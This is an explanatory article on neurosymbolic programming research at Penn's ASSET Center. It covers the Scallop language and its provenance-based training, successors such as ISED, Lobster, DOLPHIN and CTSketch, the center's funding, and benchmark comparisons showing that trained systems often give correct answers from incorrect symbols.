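# Neurosymbolic programming research at Penn's ASSET Center, including the Scallop language

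## What neurosymbolic programming is and who works on it at Penn

Neurosymbolic programming combines neural networks with ordinary programs. The neural networks turn raw input, such as an image or text, into symbols, and explicit code or logic computes the answer from them. A symbol is a discrete item that a person can read, such as "this digit is 3" or "this leaf has a smooth edge". At the University of Pennsylvania, a group around Mayur Naik and Rajeev Alur builds languages and training methods for such programs. Its best-known product is Scallop, a language in which the programmer writes the symbolic part as logical rules. The group argues that these systems are easier to understand and check than neural networks alone.

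*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a system that takes a picture of the handwritten formula 1 + 3/5 and must return its value, 1.6. A convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, recognizes the characters 1, +, 3, / and 5. A program then parses the string, so that division comes before addition, and calculates the result.

The network handles the variety of handwriting, which nobody has managed to capture in rules, and the program does the arithmetic exactly without any training examples. A network trained to go straight from picture to number would have to learn both skills at once. Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024) report in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* that such networks struggle because the characters combine in so many ways and the answers are rational numbers. Their own program for the task is a few lines of Python that join the characters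 into a string and pass it to Python's built-in evaluator.

### Training on answers alone

Training the network would be routine if every handwritten character were labelled, but usually they aren't. The alternative is weak supervision, which the Scallop paper also calls algorithmic supervision. It means training on inputs and final answers only, without labels for the symbols in between. The system is given the picture and the number 1.6, and has to learn what a 3 looks like from many such pairs.

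Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning via Integrating Neural Perception, Grammar Parsing, and Symbolic Reasoning*, a paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the formula dataset and set out the problem mathematically. Let $x$ be the picture, $z$ a string of characters and $y$ the answer. The network, with parameters $\theta$, gives each string a probability $p_\theta(z|x)$. The program $f$ turns each string into one result. The probability that the system gives the right answer is then

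$$p(y|x) = \sum_{z\,:\,f(z)=y} p_\theta(z|x)$$

Training increases this sum. The sum includes every string that evaluates to $y$, and the formula doesn't favour the one that is actually on the page. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example with two candidate readings, 7 + 2 and 3 × 3, which both evaluate to 9. The picture shows 1 + 2, so both readings are wrong, and training makes the network less likely to predict a 7. If the label had been 9, training would have rewarded both readings, although at most one could match the picture.

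Training mostly resolves the ambiguity in this task. The same network reads the characters in all 10,000 formulas, so if it regularly misread 7 + 2 as 3 × 3, it would get many other answers wrong. Misreadings can persist in other tasks, where the program constrains the readings less or there are fewer possible answers.

Sheer numbers are a further obstacle. With fourteen possible characters and up to seven positions there are more than 100 million strings of the greatest length, most of them not valid formulas, and an untrained network rarely hits on one with the right value. REINFORCE, an older method that samples strings and rewards the successful ones, learns nothing from a sample that earns no reward. The UCLA team's remedy was to work backwards from the correct answer through the parsed formula, find the most probable change that would produce that answer, and train on the corrected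 string as if it were a label. (The correction is certain to give the right number. It may still be the wrong reading.)

In the Scallop paper's comparison, the REINFORCE version reached 3.4 percent accuracy on the formulas, while the UCLA method reached 98.5 percent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues later reached 88.27 percent with REINFORCE after switching it to a network from another team's code. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the implementation rather than the method.

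Penn's researchers have addressed the difficulty in two ways. Scallop extends Datalog, a logic language of if-then rules over database tables, so that the computer can calculate how the answer would change if the network's prediction for a symbol changed. ISED, a method by Solko-Breslin and colleagues, doesn't require the program to be written in such a language. It samples strings from the network's probabilities, normally 100 per training example, runs the program on each, and uses the results to estimate how the answer would change.

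ISED needs only a program's inputs and outputs, so the "program" can even be a call to GPT-4, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, often by prompting alone). One of the paper's tasks is to identify a leaf as one of eleven species, with 330 training images. A network reports the leaf's margin, shape and texture, and then either a hand-written decision tree or GPT-4 names the plant. The tree version scored 82.32 percent and the GPT-4 version 79.95 percent. Their accuracy is close, but a botanist can read and check only the decision tree. The paper uses the term "neural programs" for the broader class that includes both versions, and only some systems in that class have a second stage that people can inspect.

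### The ASSET Center, its people and its money

Most of this work is based at the ASSET Center (AI-Enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy). Penn Engineering opened the center in the summer of 2022 with Alur as director, and it soon had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students. It also studies many other topics, including fairness, privacy, robotics and the statistics of uncertainty.

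Alur is still its director. His field is formal methods, which uses mathematical logic to specify what a system must do and to prove that it does it. He won the Knuth Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, in 2024. On his Penn web page, Alur explains that his current work is motivated by the growing use of machine learning in driverless cars and medical devices, which need safety guarantees and therefore learning algorithms that incorporate logical reasoning.

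Naik's background is in program analysis, the automatic examination of code for bugs. He wrote his 2008 Stanford dissertation on finding a class of concurrency errors in Java programs, and later led a large software-analysis project built on Datalog, which partly explains Scallop's use of that language. He now holds the Misra Family chair in computer science. His Penn faculty page lists his current interest as combining large language models with symbolic reasoning, applied to mathematics, clinical decisions and software security. He also founded Rabdos AI, a startup that produces expert reasoning data. Eric Wong, an assistant professor in the same department, co-wrote the ISED paper and supervises students who work on explaining what models do.

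In April 2026, Amazon Web Services gave $840,000 to support twelve doctoral students at the center, Pappas (2026) reported in *Twelve ASSET Center Ph.D. Students Named 2026 AWS Fellows*. One of them, Seewon Choi, works with Alur on scaling the training of neurosymbolic programs. Another, Mayank Keoliya, works with Naik on predicting disease from health records. The program of the ASSET Center's *AWS ASSET Trustworthy AI Symposium*, scheduled for September 11, listed Amazon vice president Byron Cook as keynote speaker.

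Public money has paid for much of the research. The Scallop paper credits the US defense research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of Naval Research. The ISED paper credits the NSF, a gift from Amazon and ARPA-H, the federal agency for advanced health research. The ARPA-H money comes from a four-year, $7 million award for a project that Alur leads with Naik, Wong and several physicians. According to the ASSET Center's *AI Meets Medicine*, the team will combine data-driven models with symbolic reasoning to predict how patients with breast cancer, heart attacks or sepsis respond to treatment.

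Med-Scallop, a separate medical project that carries Scallop's name, is a framework and open-access software tool for electronic health records. In October 2025, Penn DBEI, the medical school's department of biostatistics, epidemiology and informatics, announced a grant for it from the National Institutes of Health. The biostatistician Qi Long leads the project, with Naik and with Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University. ScienceDex's *Qi Long* page, which draws on NIH records, lists about $653,000 for fiscal year 2025. The plan includes a study of whether the explanations are clinically valid and usable; the benchmark papers have no such study. As of December 2026, PubMed lists no paper under the name Med-Scallop, and no release of the software can be found.

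### The group's case for explicit symbols

In *Neurosymbolic Systems for Trustworthy AI*, an October 2025 research brief, Alur and Naik observe that the best models still make mistakes on simple problems. The industry usually responds with more data and bigger models, an approach that "does not guarantee reliability or interpretability". They propose connecting neural networks, including language models, to database query engines, constraint solvers and graph algorithms. The resulting systems would produce "explicit symbolic artifacts for analysis and verification". The brief lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Philips and Toyota as collaborators. It proposes future work and reports no experiments.

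Alur had made the argument at more length that August in a talk, *Learning Symbols for Trustworthy AI* (Alur, 2025). In it he asks what would let people act on an AI system's recommendation, setting aside the debate over artificial general intelligence. He claims that explicit symbols help with accuracy, reasoning, explainability and verifiability, "and thus, trust". His reasons are that the symbols passed between the components explain the answer, and that the components written in classical programming languages are "deterministic, have 100% accuracy", and can be audited by established techniques.

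One example in the talk is a short story about two families. Cristina has two daughters, Sheila and Diana, and Diana's father is Jonathan. Ruth has a son, Jeremy, whose uncle is Jonathan. When asked how Ruth and Sheila are related, ChatGPT replied that the text established no connection. The neurosymbolic version uses a GPT model only to extract the stated relationships, then applies logical rules to derive that Sheila is Ruth's niece.

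The story identifies Jonathan as Diana's father but not as Sheila's. Some rule has to supply that link by assuming that sisters share a father, which can fail for half-sisters, so ChatGPT's answer was defensible on a strict reading. The example is still useful, though not quite for the reason given, because laying out the relationships and rules lets anyone find the weak step and decide whether to accept it. "100% accuracy" means only that the program applies its rules without error, and the rules may still be wrong about the world.

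A single reply from an unspecified version of ChatGPT is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, and the case for neurosymbolic programming no longer rests on such failures. Naik's faculty page says that language models are beginning to produce research-level mathematics and that the bottleneck is moving from generating proofs to trusting them. On this view, checking becomes more important as models improve, because people will rely on them for harder things.

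The talk's medical example is closer to what the funders want. Alur's team is building a system to forecast whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis within four hours. A neural network processes the patient's record and produces six measurements, including platelet count, creatinine and blood pressure. A program then uses them to compute the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. A physician who doubts the forecast could see which measurement led to it.

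### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Trustworthy" covers several different properties in these arguments, and a system can have some of them without the others.

- The symbols are readable: a person can look at what the network handed over and understand it. This holds almost by design, since the programmer chooses the vocabulary. It has practical value too. By reading the symbols in their own systems, Li and colleagues at Penn traced most errors to the networks; on a test of kinship stories, the language network extracted only 84.69 percent of the relationships correctly.
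- The symbols are correct: they match what is in the picture or the text. Weak supervision does not check this. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025), a position paper from Penn, shows a Scallop-trained system that labelled a large blue sphere "small" and still answered the question correctly.
- The program is correct: its rules do what the task requires. For sepsis, the accepted definition calls for a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score together with a suspected infection. A program that computed the score perfectly and ignored the infection would run exactly as written and still diagnose wrongly.
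- The whole system is correct: its final answers are right on the inputs it will meet in use. A test set measures this for a sample of inputs. A proof would have to cover the network as well as the program.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the symbols are correct, as the blue sphere example shows, and a correct program will still compute with a misread digit. But if the symbols and the program are both correct, the answer will be too.

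A system is interpretable in a weak sense if people can read its symbols, and in a strong sense if those symbols are also correct, so that the explanation they give is true. The physician in the sepsis case needs the strong sense, because a clear explanation is no use if it describes measurements the patient does not have. A system is verifiable if someone can show by analysis that a stated property holds for every input in a defined range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. This is often feasible for the program half with the tools of Alur's field. It is much harder for the whole system, because the property also depends on the network's output for images or records that nobody has seen yet.

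## Scallop: how it works and how well it performs

Scallop began as a faster alternative to DeepProbLog. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extended ProbLog, a logic language whose facts have probabilities, so that a neural network could supply those probabilities. According to *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021), the system answers a query by turning the logic into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of calculations, and feeding in the network's probabilities. Training also needs the gradient, which is how much a small change in each network output would change the answer's probability. DeepProbLog calculates both the probability and the gradient exactly, which can take a very long time.

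In 2021, Huang, Li and colleagues presented the first version of Scallop at the NeurIPS conference, in *Scallop: From Probabilistic Deductive Databases to Scalable Differentiable Reasoning*. They replaced Prolog, the language ProbLog is based on, with the simpler Datalog and gave up the guarantee of exact probabilities. The user chooses how many proofs the system keeps for each conclusion, where a proof is a set of input facts sufficient to derive it. Keeping fewer proofs makes the calculation faster but less accurate. On questions about images, this version beat two models built for the task by 12.42 and 21.66 percent.

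The 2021 version of Scallop could not express "not" or count, and five of the eight applications in the 2023 paper need one or the other. Li and colleagues added both in the 2023 version, along with a formal definition of the language and a connection to PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks.

### A program for the PacMan maze

Li and colleagues explain Scallop with a simplified PacMan game. The maze is a five-by-five grid with a player, a goal and up to five enemies, all in new positions each time. The computer receives an image of the maze and chooses to go up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and nobody labels what is in the cells.

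A convolutional network classifies one cell at a time. Its output goes into relations, which are database tables. A row might record that the player is in cell (2, 3) with probability 0.96. The rules below are a simplified version of the program and use a single letter for each cell.

```
rel safe(c) = cell(c), not enemy(c)
rel path(c, c) = safe(c)
rel path(a, c) = path(a, b), next_to(b, c, _), safe(c)
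rel move(d) = player(p), next_to(p, b, d), path(b, g), goal(g)
rel too_many_goals() = n := count(c: goal(c)), n > 1
```

If everything to the right of the equals sign holds, so does the part on the left. Commas mean "and", while two rules with the same name on the left mean "or".

The `safe` rule uses negation to define a cell as safe if it has no enemy. The `path` rules are recursive, meaning that `path` appears in its own definition. Every safe cell has a path to itself, and any path can grow by one safe neighbouring cell. The `move` rule then selects a direction `d` if the next cell in that direction has a safe path to the goal. Because the recursion has no fixed length, the same rules work on a larger maze.

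The last rule uses aggregation, a calculation over a whole table. It counts the goals and reports a violation if there is more than one. Training penalizes the network for these violations. Scallop restricts both negation and aggregation to avoid paradoxes. For example, the compiler rejects a rule that makes a fact true if that same fact is not true.

The full program also gives every cell a probability of 0.99, which slightly penalizes each step. This multiplies the probability of a two-cell path by about 0.98 and that of an eight-cell path by about 0.92, so the shorter path gets a higher probability if both are equally safe.

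### Provenance, step by step

To train the network through these rules, Scallop attaches extra information to each fact, such as a probability or a set of proofs, and tracks it through the reasoning. Li and colleagues adapted this idea, called provenance, from database theory. They call the information on a single fact its tag, and Scallop handles tags in four steps.

1. It gives each input fact a tag based on the network's probability. Facts that are certain get a tag meaning "true".
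2. Whenever a rule combines facts, it combines their tags too, using one operation for "and" ($\otimes$), one for "or" ($\oplus$) and one for "not" ($\ominus$).
3. It applies the rules repeatedly until another pass would change nothing. This state is a fixed point.
4. It converts the tag of each answer into a probability and a gradient, which PyTorch uses to adjust the network.

In ordinary Datalog, negation removes any cell that holds an enemy from the safe cells. In Scallop, a cell that holds an enemy with probability 0.8 stays in the `safe` table with probability 0.2. If the network is wrong about the enemy, the gradient can still reach that prediction and correct it.

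Li and colleagues trace Scallop's repeated passes on a three-by-three maze, where it looks for a path between two cells two steps apart. On the second pass, Scallop finds the direct path, but that path runs through a probable enemy and gets a tag of only 0.1. Scallop tries detours on later passes and finds one with a tag of 0.9 on the sixth. The seventh pass changes nothing, so Scallop stops. Ordinary Datalog would have stopped after four passes, before reaching the best path.

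### Three ways to calculate with tags

The four steps do not specify what a tag is or how the operations work. Scallop has eight built-in ways of defining them that produce gradients, and Li and colleagues describe three in detail.

Max-min takes the smaller probability for "and" and the larger for "or", so a conclusion's score is the probability of the least likely fact in its best proof. This is very fast, but the scores aren't true probabilities, and the gradient reaches at most one input fact.

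Add-multiply multiplies probabilities for "and" and adds them for "or", capping the sum at 1. Adding is correct only if the alternatives are mutually exclusive. Two independent proofs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 1.7, which is capped at 1, but the correct probability is 0.98. To guarantee that the repetition ends, the method doesn't wait for the tags to stop changing, so it is less suited to complicated recursive programs.

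Top-k proofs, the method from 2021, uses a list of proofs as the tag. A proof's probability is the product of its facts' probabilities. After each operation, Scallop discards all but the $k$ most probable proofs, along with any that contradict themselves. At the end, it calculates the probability that at least one of the remaining proofs holds.

That final calculation, called weighted model counting, takes the most computation. Proofs often share facts, as when two paths through the maze use the same cell, so adding the proofs' probabilities would count some situations twice. The direct way to avoid this is to check every combination of true and false facts and add up the probabilities of those in which the conclusion holds. With $n$ uncertain facts there are $2^n$ combinations. The PacMan maze has 25 cells and three relations, which makes 75 facts and about $4 \times 10^{22}$ combinations.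 Scallop uses a compact diagram of the formula to avoid listing them all, but the problem is #P-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are intractable in general, so a small $k$ helps by keeping the formula short.

### An example with two digits

Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits. Digit A is a 1 with probability 0.8 or a 2 with probability 0.2. Digit B is a 1 with probability 0.3 or a 2 with probability 0.7. Each digit has exactly one value, and the training label is their sum, 3.

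There are two proofs. The first, A = 1 and B = 2, has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The second, A = 2 and B = 1, has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. They can't both be true, so the exact answer is their sum, 0.62. Add-multiply also returns 0.62. Top-1 proof keeps only the more probable proof and returns 0.56. Max-min takes the smaller probability in each proof, 0.7 and 0.2, and returns the larger, 0.7.

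The gradients differ more than the answers do. The last four columns show how fast the result rises with each of the network's probabilities.

| Method | Sum is 3 | A = 1 | A = 2 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Add-multiply | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Top-1 proof | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Max-min | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the picture shows a 2 and then a 1, so the reading the network considers more likely is wrong. Top-1 proof gives credit only to the wrong reading. The exact method gives credit to both, but more to the wrong one. The two probabilities for digit A must add up to 1, so raising A = 1 lowers A = 2. The net effect on the result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which still pushes the network towards A = 1. This push is weaker than with top-1 proof, but other training examples have to correct the mistake.

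The result also depends on each digit having only one value. A solver that treated the four facts as independent would allow both proofs to be true at once and get 0.5864. In one version of Scallop's top-k proofs, the programmer can declare facts mutually exclusive, and Scallop then discards any proof that gives one digit two values.

Li and colleagues recommend starting with top-k proofs and $k = 3$, but max-min or add-multiply did better on some tasks. Users choose among them by trial and error, as they do with other training settings.

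### The results of 2023

Li and colleagues tested Scallop on eight applications, from arithmetic with handwritten digits to matching video clips with descriptions. The logical part of each application took 2 to 51 lines of code. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the strongest language model in the comparison was a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the task.

Scallop's most striking result is on PacMan, where the program reached the goal in 99.4 percent of test games after 50 training games. A deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the reward of each move directly from the image, reached it in 84.9 percent after 50,000. But Scallop's programmers supplied the rules of the game, as the paper acknowledges, while the Q-network had to learn them. Scallop's network also had an easier task because its image was already divided into cells. The two systems were therefore not learning the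 same thing, but the comparison shows how much training a few lines of correct knowledge can save.

The comparison on handwritten formulas is fairer because the specialized method from UCLA also has the rules of arithmetic built in. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on all 10,000 formulas, half of them, or a quarter. MAPO is a variant of REINFORCE that stores and reuses successful samples.

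| Training data | Scallop (5 proofs) | UCLA method | MAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.85 | 98.5 | 71.7 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 95.7 | 9.5 |
| 25% | 92.95 | 93.3 | 5.1 |

Scallop performs about as well as a method designed for this one task, which is a good result for a general language. MAPO's collapse in performance is harder to interpret. MAPO had the same arithmetic available, so having a program isn't enough to make training efficient. However, the plain REINFORCE score in the same comparison later turned out to depend heavily on the implementation.

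Scallop trained much faster than DeepProbLog. For sums of two digits, one pass through the training data took DeepProbLog 21,430 seconds, almost six hours. Scallop took 72 seconds with three proofs and 185 seconds with ten. No sum of two digits has more than ten proofs (the sum 9 has exactly ten), so with ten proofs Scallop discarded none and was still more than 100 times faster. Most of the speed-up on this task must therefore come from other parts of the design.

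Dropping proofs becomes essential with four digits, because there are 670 ways for them to add up to 18. Scallop took 77 seconds per pass when it kept three proofs and 4,329 seconds when it kept ten. DeepProbLog spent 40 days on 4,000 examples, about a quarter of the training data.

On the kinship stories, Scallop was 25 percent more accurate than the other models, including the GPT-3 trained on the task. It also did better on chains of relationships longer than those in its training data. In one setup the researchers wrote 92 facts by hand, for example that a father's mother is a grandmother, and in another the system learned them. The main weakness was the language network, which extracted 84.69 percent of relationships correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all three relationships in a three-step chain right only about 61 percent of the time. Constraints such as "if Bob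 is Alice's father, Alice is his son or daughter" can expose some of the errors.

The paper gives less evidence for interpretability than for accuracy. The evidence is mainly a few video segments from a computer game, for which the network output symbols such as "climb, up" and "collect, coin". The symbols matched what happened on screen, and a person could use them to see why the system had paired a clip with a description. Li and colleagues don't report how often such symbols were correct across the whole video test set, so the kinship figure, which counts errors, is more informative here.

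### Faster successors

The 2023 version of Scallop ran its logic only on a computer's central processor (CPU), while the neural network could use a much faster graphics processor (GPU). Scallop also struggled with larger problems. In tests in *CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025), it got 8.43 percent of sums of 16 digits right. With 64 digits, it exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example, even when it kept only one proof. Penn researchers have responded to these limits with three systems.

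*Lobster* (Biberstein, Li and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the original Scallop and compiles Datalog rules into code that runs on the GPU. Across eight applications, it was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, with training speed-ups between 1.2 and 16 times. With top-k proofs, however, users can keep only one proof, so the less probable reading in the digit example gets no gradient.

In *DOLPHIN* (2025), Aaditya Naik, Liu and colleagues, including Mayur Naik, let programmers write the symbolic part in Python instead of Datalog. Dolphin processes the symbols on the CPU and calculates the probabilities and gradients for many examples at once on the GPU. The researchers measured speeds between 1.7 and 47 times Scallop's, with slightly lower accuracy on the kinship stories. As with ISED, programmers can also use functions that no one has written as logical rules, though these functions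 may be harder to check than a page of Datalog.

CTSketch does not use proofs. The programmer splits the program into small parts. For example, a sum of four digits becomes two sums of two digits and then a sum of the results. For each part, CTSketch makes a table of every input and its output, compresses the table, and uses it to pass probabilities from one part to the next. It uses the compressed tables only during training. After that, it runs the original program on the network's most likely symbols, so a person can inspect the code that produces the answer.

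Choi and colleagues used this method to train a network on sums of 1,024 digits, with only the total as a label. The network then read 93.69 percent of individual digits correctly. The "high accuracy" claimed in the paper's abstract for tasks of this size applies to the digits but not to the totals, of which only 2.73 percent were right. A low score on totals doesn't necessarily mean the network reads digits poorly, because even one that reads 99 percent of digits correctly would get all 1,024 right in only about 0.003 percent of cases. A-NeSI, a rival method from another group, got 1.21 percent of the totals right while reading only 17.92 percent of the digits correctly, so accuracy on totals is a poor measure of what a network has learned here.

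Addition is also an unusually favourable case because each entry in an addition table is the row number plus the column number, so the table compresses almost perfectly. On handwritten formulas, the strongest compression kept the network from learning properly, and Choi and colleagues had to use larger tables. The method also requires splitting the program by hand, which they note may be impossible for complex tasks.

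All three systems make training cheaper, but they still rely on weak supervision, so wrong readings that give the right answer can persist.

Scallop is still available, and its website has an installation guide and a tutorial. The build instructions call for a "nightly" version of the Rust programming language, an experimental release that changes daily. The developers have archived the repository of an older engine. The fullest accounts of the language are a 132-page monograph, *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop* by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), and Ziyang Li's 2025 dissertation, which has the same main title. As of December 2026, no release or code change from 2026 can be found, so it is unclear whether anyone still maintains Scallop.

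## Trained systems against prompted foundation models: are the symbols right?

The leaf task from the ISED paper is a good test of whether readable symbols are also correct. A network predicts a leaf's margin (its edge), shape and texture, and a decision tree from a plant database uses these to name the species. There are six possible margins, such as "entire" (smooth) and "serrulate" (finely toothed), five shapes and four textures. That makes 120 combinations for eleven names, so different combinations can lead to the same name, and weak supervision supplies only the name.

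### Training through ordinary code

Scallop can train a network through the decision tree if a programmer writes the tree as logical rules, while ISED can use ordinary Python code. Its name stands for infer, sample, estimate and descend. On the leaf task, the four steps that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe work like this:

1. Infer: the network gives a probability to every possible margin, shape and texture.
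2. Sample: ISED draws 100 combinations of traits according to those probabilities and runs the tree on each.
3. Estimate: it groups the combinations by the species they led to and calculates a score for each species.
4. Descend: it compares the scores with the correct species and adjusts the network to raise the right one.

Suppose two of the sampled combinations lead to "lemon". The network gave the traits in one of them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and those in the other 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities within each combination and adding the products gives "lemon" a score of 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.24. The gradient runs only through this calculation, not the tree, so the tree can be any code. REINFORCE uses the same kind of samples but rewards each successful one separately, which gives the network a weaker signal when the program has many inputs.

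With the decision tree, REINFORCE reached 40.24 percent accuracy, Scallop 81.13 percent and ISED 82.32 percent. A network trained to predict species directly from photographs got about 76 percent, so the tree with ISED added about six points, or seven of the 110 test images. ISED is less accurate when a program has many inputs, because 100 samples then cover few of the possible input combinations. On sums of 16 digits, it got 8.13 percent right even with 1,600 samples per example, while another sampling method, designed for larger problems, got 83.52 percent.

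### Calling a foundation model from a rule

Vieira, an extension of Scallop, does without training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Programming with Foundation Models*, treat a foundation model as one more database table, whose rows the model fills in on request. A Vieira program for leaves could begin like this:

```
@clip(["entire", "serrulate", "lobed"], prompt="a leaf with a {{}} edge")
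type margin(bound img: Tensor, label: String)
rel toothed(i) = image(i, img) and margin(img, "serrulate")
```

The CLIP model scores how well a caption fits an image. The word `bound` marks the input. When a rule needs a margin, Vieira runs CLIP on the photograph and gets each label with a probability, which Scallop's rules use like any other probability. A programmer can connect a language model in the same way, for example to extract family relationships from a story.

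Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 alone with GPT-4 supplying facts to a Vieira program. The table gives accuracy in percent. Chain of thought means prompting the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4 with Vieira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 71.00 | 87.26 | 92.41 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 30.00 | 84.00 | 100.00 |
| Kinship stories | 43.10 | 24.17 | 72.50 |
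| School mathematics | 87.10 | 92.00 | 90.60 |

The program helped most where the facts were easy to extract and the reasoning was long and mechanical. In school mathematics, GPT-4 still had to devise the solution steps, so the program did little more than the arithmetic.

### Five benchmarks

If a foundation model can supply the symbols, there may be no reason to train a network for each task. Adam Stein, Neelay Velingker, Aaditya Naik, Mayur Naik and Eric Wong tested this in their May 2025 position paper, *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. In what they call neurosymbolic prompting, a prompted foundation model supplies the symbols without further training, and a program reasons over them.

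The comparison covered sums of five handwritten digits (Sum5), handwritten formulas of five characters (HWF5), leaves, the kinship stories (CLUTRR) and questions about pictures of geometric objects (CLEVR). The trained systems were Scallop and ISED. The table shows the best result for each approach, with the gaps truncated to two decimals.

| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted system | Gap |
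|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | 0.975 (Scallop) | 0.860 (GPT-4o) | +0.11 |
| HWF5 | 0.966 (Scallop) | 0.710 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | +0.25 |
| Leaf | 0.823 (ISED) | 0.509 (GPT-4o) | +0.31 |
| CLUTRR | 0.400 (Scallop) | 0.790 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −0.39 |
| CLEVR | 0.750 (Scallop) | 0.900 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −0.15 |

The trained systems did better than the prompted foundation models on three tasks and worse on two. On Sum5, one misread digit usually makes the sum wrong, so the gap in single-digit accuracy is smaller than the gap in scores. If errors are independent, a score of 0.86 corresponds to about 97 percent accuracy on single digits, and Scallop's 0.975 to about 99.5 percent. Larger models generally did better within each family, and the researchers expect the remaining gaps to keep shrinking.

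The prompted models also had help from a few examples in their prompts that showed the correct symbols, including nine for leaf shape and five for margin. Scallop and ISED trained on many more photographs, but these were labeled only with the names of the plants.

The researchers then added 3 percent random noise to the images, which left them easy for a person to read. On two of the image datasets, the trained systems lost 0.21 and 0.11 in accuracy, while the prompted systems lost 0.06 on each. The researchers conclude that training had fitted the networks to peculiarities of each dataset. That is plausible, but small networks trained on clean images are often sensitive to noise, and adding noisy images to the training data might have helped.

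### The symbol test

In the accuracy table, training beats prompting on the leaf task by a wide margin. To find out why, the researchers checked whether Scallop's symbols were right on the questions that Scallop answered correctly and neurosymbolic prompting with Gemini answered wrongly. The symbols were right in 0 percent of these cases on CLUTRR, 16 percent on Leaf and 14 percent on CLEVR.

*Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, shows a lemon leaf from this group. Scallop's network classified it as serrulate, elliptical and smooth, and the tree correctly returned lemon. Gemini classified it as entire, ovate and glossy, and the tree returned guava. Lemon leaves have fine teeth, but the teeth are hard to see in the photograph. Another picture shows a folded leaf that looks oblong. Gemini classified it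 as oblong, while Scallop's network classified it as elliptical, which is right for the species.

These examples suggest that the network may recognize the species from the leaf as a whole and then output the traits that the decision tree assigns to that species. This could happen because training rewards any traits that lead to the right name. In that case, a botanist who read "serrulate, therefore lemon" would wrongly conclude that the system had detected teeth on the leaf's edge.

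The leaf dataset has no labels for the three traits, so the researchers paid ten people on the survey site Prolific to judge them. For each trait, they chose 15 cases in which Scallop and Gemini disagreed and asked the raters whether Scallop's answer was correct. They reported agreement between the raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

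| | Margin | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that Scallop was wrong | 58.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Agreement between raters (kappa) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

These ratings are weak evidence about any particular leaf. The raters needed only a high-school education and spent about eight seconds on each question. They agreed only modestly on margin and shape, and hardly at all on texture. The position paper doesn't explain how the researchers got from these ratings to 16 percent. They may have multiplied the shares who accepted Scallop's margin and shape (0.412 × 0.40 = 0.165), but that would leave out texture and treat margin and shape as independent.

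The selection of cases matters even more, because the test leaves out every question that both systems answered correctly. Scallop's symbols were probably true more often on those questions, so 16 percent is not the overall rate of correct explanations. The selection also helps to produce the zero on CLUTRR, because when true facts can't produce the expected answer, any system that gives that answer must have a false fact somewhere. In one story, Benjamin is the uncle of Timothy, who is the father of William, who is the father of Connie. Gemini extracted these facts correctly, but the program could not produce a relationship between Benjamin and Connie from them. Scallop's network identified Benjamin as Timothy's son, which made him Connie's uncle, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. By the story's facts, he is her great-great-uncle.

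Even so, the selected group in the leaf test makes up at least half of Scallop's correct answers, because Scallop named 81.1 percent of the plants correctly and Gemini with the tree named 40.5 percent. If only 16 percent of that group had true symbols, at least two in five of Scallop's correct answers would rest on a false trait. The poor quality of the ratings makes that number uncertain, but the test shows that a system can be accurate and readable while many of its explanations are false. It does not show that Gemini's explanations are better overall, since the researchers didn't run the same check on the questions that Gemini got right and Scallop got wrong.

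### Reasoning shortcuts and their remedies

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of symbols that still gives the right final answer, so training doesn't correct it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a driverless car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network outputs a yes or no for each. Three of the four possible situations require the car to stop: a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The network could give any of the three "stop" readings to each of these situations, and the car would still stop every time. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign the readings that make the car stop when it should, but only one identifies every situation correctly.

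Neither more training examples of the same kind nor a test of the car's decisions can distinguish between the 27. The mistake appears when the rules change. Suppose that in an emergency the car may pass a red light if nobody is crossing. A car whose network classifies pedestrians as red lights would then drive into the pedestrians.

The Penn group's term "symbol hallucination" is broader than "reasoning shortcut". It covers trained networks that output symbols the input does not show but that lead to the right answer, including cases such as Benjamin's, where the program is flawed and only false symbols produce that answer.

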